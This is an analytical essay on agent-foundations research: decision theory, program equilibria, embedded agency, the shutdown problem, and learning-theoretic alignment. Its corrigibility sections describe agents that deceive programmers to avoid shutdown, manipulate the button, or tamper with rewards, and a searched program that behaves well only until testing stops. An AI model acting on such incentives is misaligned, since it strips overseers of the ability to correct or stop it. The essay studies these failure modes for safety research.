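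Another idea is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. This works when an agent faces similar choices many times, but it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. An applicant who steals once, on a random impulse, may get away with it because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. If the applicant learned from this that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would notice and not hire them.

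The problem also arises for agents built on logical inductors, according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A trader can bet that an action would turn out badly, and if the agent then avoids the action, the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet again. One attempted fix is random exploration. Agents that rely on proofs have an equivalent called the "chicken rule", which makes an agent take an action immediately if it proves that it won't.

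The five-and-ten problem is an exact test because it consists of two short programs and everyone agrees that the agent should take the $10. A theory that recommends the $5 has failed, but one that recommends the $10 may still give absurd answers on other problems, and nobody has a general standard for when a logical counterfactual is correct. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the answer looks obvious to us because we described the problem from outside, as a universe with a gap where we can insert one agent or another, and that gap doesn't exist for the agent inside. They take seriously the possibility that no counterfactuals are objectively correct, but reply that people somehow manage to take the $10 and that we still don't understand how.

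### Programs that read each other's code

One part of decision theory did have an exact question. Two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The question is whether there is a program that cooperates with programs like itself but is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

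By the 1980s, economists had found a simple program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Moshe Tennenholtz later called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by replacing their own. But this kind of cooperation is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one of the programs, the two no longer match and both defect. If each program ran the other's code instead, they would simulate each other endlessly, which is the problem that reflective oracles avoid.

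*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

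Let C₁ mean that the first FairBot cooperates, let C₂ mean that the second does, and let □ mean "arithmetic proves".

1. If arithmetic proves C₁, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □C₁ → C₂. For the same reason, □C₂ → C₁.
2. A proof of "C₁ and C₂" yields a proof of each half. Therefore □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).
3. Arithmetic can prove line 2 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it proves "C₁ and C₂".
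4. Each FairBot finds the proof that it needs, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, in an unpublished draft. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, and so do some that rely on different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because FairBot could defect and take the extra $1,000. Their improved program, PrudentBot, requires a second proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It looks for this proof in arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent. The axiom is needed because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and arithmetic can't prove the absence of such a proof without proving its own consistency.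 PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

It is harder to say which program is best. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues hoped to find a better standard by considering only programs that, like FairBot, act on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. But some of these programs punish good play. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. The first open problem the paper lists is whether any natural definition of "optimal" exists for these programs.

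The original FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that FairBots with limited searches also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Other researchers have continued to use these results. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several more programs that cooperate with themselves, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation for agents whose strategies depend on each other's.

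The exact question got a precise answer within a few years, and others could build on it. But the question left out the hard part of the original problem, which is working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. FairBot never has to do this, because its rule refers only to what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues also wrote that it does not yet follow from their result that rational agents will cooperate in such games, since real agents can't reliably exchange source code.

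### Impossible suppositions and identical algorithms

Philosophers were more critical of functional decision theory itself. Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, and published his objections in 2018. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that we have no good model of what it means to suppose something impossible. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if its function chose both boxes, box B would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

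The moral philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), called the theory a "promissory note", because nobody can tell what it recommends until someone explains its counterfactuals. In the comments, Abram Demski agreed that the problem was serious and wrote that it would be damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. He argued that if the world is a mathematical structure, imagining a different action means imagining different mathematics, even in causal decision theory. He also suggested that a robot playing against an exact copy of itself might more easily learn that it controls both than that the two run on separate computers.

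Schwarz would deny that the causal theory has the same problem. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines a person whose decision function outputs "one box", which is possible. This seems a good answer for ordinary people, who don't know their own source code. It works less well for the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which can prove what its function outputs.

MacAskill also argues that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute the negative of each answer, or the minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case it computes the same function as our calculators in a different notation. The physical device is the same either way. If the answer depends on how we choose to read the symbols,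 then so does whether Newcomb's predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore whether you should take one box.

Demski conceded that functional decision theory needs such facts, but said he needed them anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation is running. That is a reasonable answer from someone who already believes minds are computations, but it gives no way to decide about the calculator.

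Many predictors don't run anything like your algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor only looks at where you come from. MacAskill thinks functional decision theory would then treat the prediction as merely correlated with your choice and recommend taking both boxes, although taking one box in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be the theory's great attraction. Demski was willing to accept taking both boxes in some such cases. MacAskill replied that the usual reasons for taking one box never depended on how the predictor made her prediction.

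### Whether "gets the most money" is a neutral test

Yudkowsky and Soares preferred to judge decision theories by how much utility they achieve in practice. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, and people who take two tend to leave with a thousand. Causal theorists usually argue that taking both boxes is better whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected this argument because it assumes the causal theory's own account of what would happen if the agent chose differently.

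However, Yudkowsky and Soares need to compare people who follow different theories but are otherwise alike. Simply comparing wealth would favor not smoking in the lesion case, where nonsmokers are better off by the same $990,000 to $11,000, but Yudkowsky and Soares think you should smoke. An experiment could assign people to decision theories at random, let the predictor study them, and then count their money. Those who follow functional decision theory would average $990,000, and those who follow the causal theory $11,000. In the lesion case, the smokers would come out $1,000 ahead, because random assignment would give both groups the same number of lesions.

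A causal theorist can propose a different experiment, in which people are assigned to actions after the predictor has filled the boxes, using a coin toss she could not have foreseen. Those who take both boxes will average $1,000 more. Both experiments measure money and have a clear winner, but the winners differ because box B's contents can depend on the assignment in the first experiment and not in the second. The two sides were already arguing about whether to count that dependence.

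MacAskill's bomb example makes the same choice more vivid. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because she simulated you and concluded that you would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again. Functional decision theory says to take the left box. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because you know for certain what each option will bring and one is far better.

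Demski defended the recommendation. Someone who always takes the left-hand box avoids the $100 charge and has a one in 10^24 chance of finding a bomb there. On average this is the better policy unless you value your life at more than about $10^26. Demski compared a person who objects on seeing the bomb to a gambler who complains about a good bet after losing it. Another commenter was less sure, arguing that if the simulated version of you also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would take the right-hand box in case they were real, but updateless decision theory can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

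The best argument for judging people by their policies is that causal theorists would do so themselves in advance. A causal theorist who could bind herself to take one box before the predictor studied her would do it. Demski points out that both older theories would recommend switching to functional decision theory for many future problems, whereas functional decision theory recommends keeping itself. Some causal theorists reply that it can be rational to become someone who will act irrationally. MacAskill similarly says that defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though one should be the sort of person who cooperates.

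Yudkowsky and Soares also limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on which theory it follows. They could not define this exactly. If someone punishes anyone who acts as a certain follower of functional decision theory would, for example, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but following that theory always loses. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. He writes of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares over blackmail, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

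Demski thought the paper "dropped the ball" here, because an exact standard exists for a simpler class of problems. If a problem is a one-player game with stated probabilities, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility before the game begins. Updateless decision theory meets this standard by definition. But the standard does not cover uncertainty about mathematics or games with several players, which are the cases that made the problem interesting to MIRI. A causal theorist would also reject the standard, for the same reason they would reject the first experiment.

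### Academic decision theory

Functional decision theory eventually reached a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, where Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The title refers to an old story in which Death predicts whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and waits for you there. Yudkowsky and Soares had added the option of buying, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If you use the coin to choose your city, you have a 50% chance of surviving. A follower of the causal theory treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates as if she had at least a 50% chance without the coin. She therefore refuses to buy it, although she knows she will certainly die without it.

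This is a stronger case against the causal theory than the appeal to riches, because her choice conflicts with her own beliefs about what will happen. But it didn't persuade everyone. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which causal decision theory, properly spelled out, gives a bad recommendation. He suspects that Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, would say the same about that theory. Philosophers keep proposing new cases, and Schwarz discusses two papers from 2021, one by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer and one by J. Dmitri Gallow, which argue that the causal theory goes wrong in certain sequences of choices.

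Academic decision theory has gone half a century without an agreed test of which theory is right, and people still regard it as a working field. It does have standards for arguments, so people who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still agree that a proof is wrong or that a theory is incomplete. For example, decision theorists prove representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on a person's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that one such theorem, by James Joyce, also covers functional decision theory. Schwarz checked this claim against the theorem's conditions and argued that functional decision theory violates two of them.

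It would be unfair, then, to dismiss MIRI's decision theory only because it had no agreed test. But philosophers can leave a dispute between two theories unresolved indefinitely, whereas MIRI wanted to know what a well-designed machine should approximate. MacAskill doubts that the answer is any of the three theories. He expects the best procedure to program into an AI system to be much messier, and to depend on the system's environment and computing power.

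The argument was still going on in 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the complaints that the theory is too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations are implausible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes an impasse and suggests that the two sides have been trying to do different things. The two experiments with Newcomb's boxes support that suggestion, since one is about which policy to have and the other is about which action to take now. If the suggestion is right, even a complete theory of logical counterfactuals would not end the dispute about the bomb, because both sides already agree on what functional decision theory recommends there.

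## Embedded agency and research meant to clarify a question

"Embedded Agency", a 2018 survey by Demski and Garrabrant, sets out what they did not understand about agents that live inside their world. It contains no conjectures. They usually describe a natural approach, show how it fails, and then show how the natural repair fails too. In decision theory, the first of the survey's four topics, an agent that knows what it will do has trouble comparing its options. The agent could experiment to find out what each option leads to, but it may learn the wrong lesson.

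In the opening instalment, *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) introduced the subject through two characters. Alexei plays a video game and stands outside it, as AIXI stands outside its world, while Emmy is an embedded agent. They wanted an account of Emmy as good as the one AIXI gives of Alexei. Besides questions of decision theory, they asked how she could model a world bigger than herself, trust a more capable successor, and keep her own parts from working against her.

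### Three dilemmas

Many theorems about Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Researchers call this assumption realisability, or a grain of truth when it is applied to games. An embedded agent such as Emmy can't rely on it, because an exact model of her world would have to include her and wouldn't fit in her head.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. If the odds start even, they reach 729 to 1 when heads are ahead by three. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps growing and reversing, so the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

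Demski and Garrabrant point out that one guarantee holds even without realisability. If the learner gives a hypothesis the starting probability π, then its total score, measured in logarithms of probability, never falls more than log(1/π) behind that hypothesis's score. But this guarantee covers predictions, not actions, and the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realisability. A formal version of the problem would need to state which hypotheses a small reasoner can hold and how well it should be able to act when all of them are false.

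"Embedded Agency" uses the term robust delegation for the problem of trusting a successor, and includes both the Löbian obstacle and Goodhart's law under it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If you pick basketball players by height alone, the tallest will usually be worse than the general trend predicts. Pushing harder on a measure can also lead to cases where it is unrelated to what you want.

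Jessica Taylor's quantiliser (2015) is a way to optimise less hard. Suppose your scores for plans drawn from a distribution you trust are off by c points on average. A quantiliser draws a plan from the same distribution, but only from the top-scoring fraction f. Even if all the error falls in that fraction, the chosen plan's score is too high by at most c/f points on average. If c is 1 point and f is 1%, the limit is 100 points.

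The bound is exact, but it requires a trusted distribution and an estimate of c, and nobody has a general method for finding either. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilise. A formal version of the delegation problem would need to define what it means for a successor to serve your goals when you can't write those goals down. Demski and Garrabrant worry that a successor might be malicious, but admit that "we don't even know what it means not to be".

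"Embedded Agency" illustrates its last topic, subsystem alignment, with a search for a program that prints 1 forever, when a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand the code, so you run it and watch. To rule out every bad program of length L, you would have to watch for as long as the slowest of them takes to print a 0. This waiting time is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

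The untrustworthy program stands for one that a search might find by accident. A search for programs that perform well, if the space of programs is rich enough, might find one that is itself pursuing a goal and performs well only until testing stops. To prove that a search won't find such a program, someone would first have to define that kind of program. Demski and Garrabrant call an algorithm an optimiser if one can "naturally" interpret it as doing "significant" work to find something that scores highly, and a formal definition would have to replace both words. Nate Soares asked in 2018 whether there is a loophole-free way to limit the amount of optimisation going on inside an optimiser. His question could become a conjecture once somebody defined how to measure that amount.

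### Posing the problem as the product

Soares thinks all this is much of the work, though it is preliminary by the usual standards of mathematics. His reason is that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Besides the history of infinity, he offers two examples from science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects with the help of a picture he couldn't formalise, and filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations. Archimedes worked out areas and volumes that now belong to calculus, long before anyone could teach calculus as a general method. Soares argues that both fields grew quickly once people could pass the intuitions on accurately.

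These examples support the idea that good intuitions can come long before a formal theory. But Faraday could see whether a needle moved, and Archimedes proved many of his results by a method that other geometers could check. Both could find out whether they were wrong while their ideas were still informal. Researchers on embedded agency have had fewer opportunities to do so.

Soares also gives an example from his own field, writing that conversations about AI risk in 1998 went in circles and that people said things that now sound confused, such as that we could always unplug a dangerous machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the off switch to make a similar point in a 2016 email, which Soares published with his comments on the outside reviews of MIRI's papers. Yudkowsky describes people starting with jokes that whoever holds the switch might be in danger. Progress begins, he writes, when someone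 proposes a way to make an AI accept the switch, others find out why the proposal fails, and everyone can see that there is an open problem. A solution for an agent with unlimited computing power comes later, and one that works in practice much later still.

Yudkowsky wrote that "the planetary benefit is mainly from posing understandable problems crisply enough" for people to see that they are open. He expected later benefit to come from simple properties of the solutions. He regarded a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still flailing around, and expected any idea that ended up in a safe AI to take about three paragraphs to explain.

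### The off switch

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a technique called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI with a switch that changes its goal from one to another, where the AI wants to keep the switch working but doesn't want to prevent or cause its use. Yudkowsky wrote that the original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress.

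Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong among them, studied a version of the idea in a small model. An agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. It has a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function that meets at least five conditions:

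1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will give something up to make the press less likely, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. If the reward is too high, the agent will instead give something up to make the press more likely, and might do harm on purpose so that the programmers shut it down. A reward that is right at the start can also become too low, for example if the agent wins a lottery and then has more to lose from a shutdown.

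Utility indifference adjusts the payment to each first action a. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus the correction

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a).

The first term compensates the agent for the utility it would have expected if the button had not been pressed, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent shuts down when told to and won't give up anything to change the probability of a press.

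They also found two faults. One is that the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its subsystems obedient, because the correction cancels whatever the agent would lose under U_S. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend a moment making sure that the machines stop when someone presses the button.

A coin toss shows the other fault. Suppose U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time. This violates condition 3, and a similar example violates condition 2. Armstrong's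 own version doesn't lead the agent to build such an arm, but it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

Anyone can check the arithmetic of the arm, whatever they think of MIRI. In this respect Yudkowsky's claim is well supported, because a vague worry had become a list of conditions and a proposal that demonstrably failed some of them. The list is less exact than it looks, though. Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between conditions 4 and 5, since they couldn't say how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour before it returns to maximising U_N. They also took U_S as given, although it isn't obvious what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

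### What later researchers did with the conditions

Several later papers used the list as a standard. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that its method meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an extension for condition 4. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) deliberately gives up condition 3 and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, so that an agent that escapes control will switch itself off. This proposal has to answer the 2015 objection that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button.

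The philosopher Elliott Thornley kept the requirements about the button and about competence but dropped the one about successors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does the same. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. A designer therefore has to give up one of the assumptions or build an agent with no preference between the two. Thornley later proposed a way to do the second, using agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length and so won't give anything up to make their own history longer.

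In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adopts all five conditions as the definition of corrigibility and proves that no single reward function can satisfy them in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can get more than any ordinary reward by tampering with its reward signal, and the reward function gives positive scores to some catastrophes. It isn't surprising that an agent which maximises reward goes wrong when it has so much to gain from tampering.

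Nayebi then combines five utility functions in strict order of importance. The most important gives the agent a point for waiting for the human's decision and takes one away if it acts without waiting or switches itself off. No reward for the task can outweigh this. For a model with a single round, Nayebi proves that the agent meets every condition except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there. Another theorem bounds the probability of a violation when agents act over many rounds and create other agents.

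Nayebi's solution succeeds by the conditions listed in 2015. But in the same paper, Soares and colleagues argue against adding penalties to an agent that would otherwise want to resist, which they compare to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist. Nayebi's strict ordering is stronger than an ordinary penalty, since the agent can't trade obedience for anything else. Still, it works by rewarding the agent directly for deferring, which may not be what Soares and colleagues hoped to understand, so a solution can apparently satisfy the conditions without answering the question that motivated them.

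Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the conditions capture the danger. Arguments about existential risk depend on whether an agent would resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, and the theorems don't show that it would without further assumptions about its goals. Thorstad also drops the condition that forbids an agent from causing the shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent about to do something terrible might do well to encourage someone to press it. And an agent could prefer to continue but prefer to stop if asked, like a dog that would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when told. These objections are serious, and they are much easier to make against numbered conditions than against a general unease about off switches.

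### Boundaries and time

In 2020 Scott Garrabrant formalized some of the material in "Embedded Agency" by introducing Cartesian frames, which describe the boundary between an agent and its environment. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell contains the world that results. The same worlds can fill many tables, so researchers can compare different places to draw the boundary. They can also define what an agent can observe. For example, an agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. But each table gives the result of every action, which is the function that Emmy was supposed to lack.

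Garrabrant's finite factored sets (2021) address how to tell what comes before what. The framework starts with a finite set of possible worlds. A partition divides this set into non-overlapping parts. Any question about the worlds, such as "Did it rain?", gives a partition with one part for each answer. A factorisation is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that if you choose one part from each factor, exactly one world lies in all the parts you chose. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorisation of it. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that together determine its answer. One question comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

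For example, suppose someone sends a single bit over a noisy line. The sender sends a 1 with probability 20%, and the line flips the bit with probability 10%, regardless of its value.

| Sent | Received | Flipped | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 72% |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | no | 18% |

"Sent" and "flipped" form a factorisation of these four worlds, because choosing a value for each picks out exactly one row. The history of "sent" contains only the factor "sent", and the history of "received" contains both factors, so "sent" comes before "received".

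Someone who had only the probabilities, and didn't know which bit came first, could work this out too. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two questions share no factor exactly when the questions are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. The person could therefore assume that any independence in the table reflects separate histories rather than coincidence.

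1. "Sent" and "flipped" are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. If you know what arrived and whether the line flipped it, you know what the sender sent. Every factor in the history of "sent" must therefore be in the history of "received" or of "flipped". Line 1 rules out "flipped", so the history of "sent" lies inside that of "received".
3. By the same reasoning, the history of "flipped" also lies inside that of "received". The history of "received" therefore contains at least one factor that the history of "sent" does not, and "sent" comes strictly earlier.

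The usual methods for inferring causes from data, which follow Judea Pearl, start with a fixed list of variables. If the list contained only the bit sent and the bit received, these methods could find that the two are correlated but not which came first. Garrabrant's method also considers questions built from the variables, such as whether the bit was flipped. This method still has limits. If the sender sent 0s and 1s equally often, whether the bit was flipped would be independent of the bit received as well as of the bit sent. At least one of these independences would be a coincidence, and we couldn't tell which from the data.

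Finite factored sets are a precise theory of time with a substantial theorem, developed by someone who had spent years on informal puzzles. But a theory of time wasn't among the open problems listed in "Embedded Agency", and finite factored sets don't solve any of those problems. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) took a more direct approach in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to formalise and prove common claims about how AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, which still lacked exact statements several years after the survey.

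### Judging a clarification without a theorem

In the short reference entry *Deconfusion*, Demski notes that the term can apply to any subject, not just AI. Practitioners have suggested several ways to tell whether deconfusion is working. Soares looks at whether other people can learn the clearer concepts without repeating the original struggle. He also looks for confusion in his own explanations. He writes that if someone pressed him on what he means by "optimization", he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense, so he must still be confused about it.

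Demski's 2022 post "Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion" proposed a method that involves more than introspection, adapted from a procedure that Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center had used. A builder proposes a solution or a definition, and a breaker looks for a plausible case in which it fails. The builder then has to repair the proposal or state an assumption that excludes the case. One person can play both parts. The work on the off switch went much like this, with the fixed payment and utility indifference as proposals, and the lottery and the little arm as the cases that broke them. The method can show that an idea is wrong before anyone has a theorem, but it tests the idea only against cases that somebody has thought of.

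Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, warned in a 2021 post against formalising too early, because people can spend a long time studying the properties of a definition that leaves out whatever confused them. Shimi preferred to ask what a concept is for and then check whether the clearer version helps with that purpose. This test is useful for the list of five conditions, since Nayebi's agent meets most of them in a way that the people who wrote the list might not find enlightening.

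A critic can object that the researchers judge their own work by these standards. Soares writes that MIRI has some history of success at such work "according to me, at least". He also explains that a clarification usually sounds obvious once stated, and Yudkowsky predicts in his email that reviewers will think they could have come up with the best ideas themselves. That may well be true, but reviewers would react the same way to a trivial idea, so their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence either way. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, which made the work even harder for outsiders to judge.

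Demski and Garrabrant defended their approach as driven by curiosity about a central puzzle, and so closer to science than to engineering. *We are confused about agency* accepts that following curiosity can be a good way to do research but says the argument "frequently justifies cope", meaning that people use it to excuse a lack of results.

The best answer to the objection is that people outside MIRI have used the conditions on shutdown without having to share anyone's feeling of being less confused. Nayebi could test a design against the list, and Thorstad could argue that part of it was wrong. However, "Corrigibility" came out three years before "Embedded Agency", which mentions the problem only briefly, under robust delegation. "Corrigibility" is therefore better evidence for the value of posing problems than for the value of the survey, which has no comparable list of conditions for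 any of its four topics.

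## The same questions restated in learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI has supported, also wants a general mathematical theory of agents. But she wants the answers to be theorems about what an agent can learn and how fast, which is how machine learning theorists already state their results. She set out this agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023). Like MIRI's 2014 agenda, it starts from AIXI and what AIXI leaves out.

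Kosoy takes cryptography as one of her models. A proof there shows that a protocol is secure if a list of stated assumptions holds, and she hopes to find the same kind of proof that a particular AI design is aligned. Someone would still have to check the assumptions, since a protocol that relies on passwords being hard to guess doesn't protect a person who uses a birthday.

Kosoy focuses on learning partly because it can be defined exactly. By her definition, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves as well as it could if it knew the fact. Anyone who expects an AI system to learn what people value can then ask whether it will have enough information to do so in a practical amount of time. She also wants guarantees that hold in every environment of some class. AIXI does well on average over a vast collection of possible worlds, but that doesn't guarantee it would do well in ours. Human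 brains evolved for gathering berries and running from lions but can also design rockets, which Kosoy takes as a hint that some broader guarantee exists.

Kosoy had already treated logical uncertainty this way in "Optimal Predictors", her 2016 work with Alexander Appel, which her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) gives as *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. For a problem that no fast program can solve, with inputs drawn from a known distribution, an estimator is optimal if no other fast program has an average squared error that is lower by more than a negligible amount. Outside reviewers had mixed opinions of the work, but it defined success by what fast programs can do, whereas logical induction has no useful guarantee about speed.

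### Regret, traps and realizability

Suppose an agent receives a reward in each of T rounds. Its regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for its environment minus the agent's own expected total. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in some class. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the agent's average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

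Some classes of environments have no such bound. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a room where it earns 1 in every round and the other to a room where it earns nothing, and it can't leave either room. The class contains two environments that differ only in which door is which. Whatever the agent's strategy, in one of them it will pick the bad door with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret there is at least T/2. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes like this traps. Most regret bounds cover only environments without traps, which limits their use for a programme meant to prevent catastrophes, and her report lists traps as an unsolved problem.

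Even without traps, a simple environment can take a long time to learn. If an agent earns nothing until it types a password of 20 binary digits, it will need about half a million attempts on average. Yet a short program can describe the environment, and the agent is never more than about 20 keystrokes from the reward. Kosoy concludes that no general bound can depend only on how complex an environment is and how quickly the agent can get around in it.

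The usual bounds also assume realizability, which an embedded agent can't rely on because none of its hypotheses can describe the whole world exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) traces this to irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't work through a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself does.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that a learner always has to run its hypotheses. Suppose a learner has to work out which of two functions it has been given. Both take a network of points. One returns the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, and the other returns the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are hard to compute, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about a network of n points that are all connected to each other, because the first function returns n and the second returns 1.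 The reply conceded the point but called such cases contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### Sets of probabilities in place of one

From 2020, Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent values each action by its lowest expected utility across the set. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had derived this rule in 1989 from axioms about preferences, and Kosoy and Appel set out to build a theory of learning around it.

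Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 35 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 on tails costs 45 cents. The chance of tails is at least 0.4, so the agent's options look like this:

| Purchase | Cost | Lowest expected payout | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 35¢ | 30¢ | −5¢ |
| Tails ticket | 45¢ | 40¢ | −5¢ |
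| Both | 80¢ | 100¢ | +20¢ |
| Neither | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

The agent refuses either ticket alone but buys the pair, which pays $1 however the coin lands. A Bayesian who thought every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.6 equally likely would treat it as 0.45 and buy either ticket alone, expecting to gain 10 cents.

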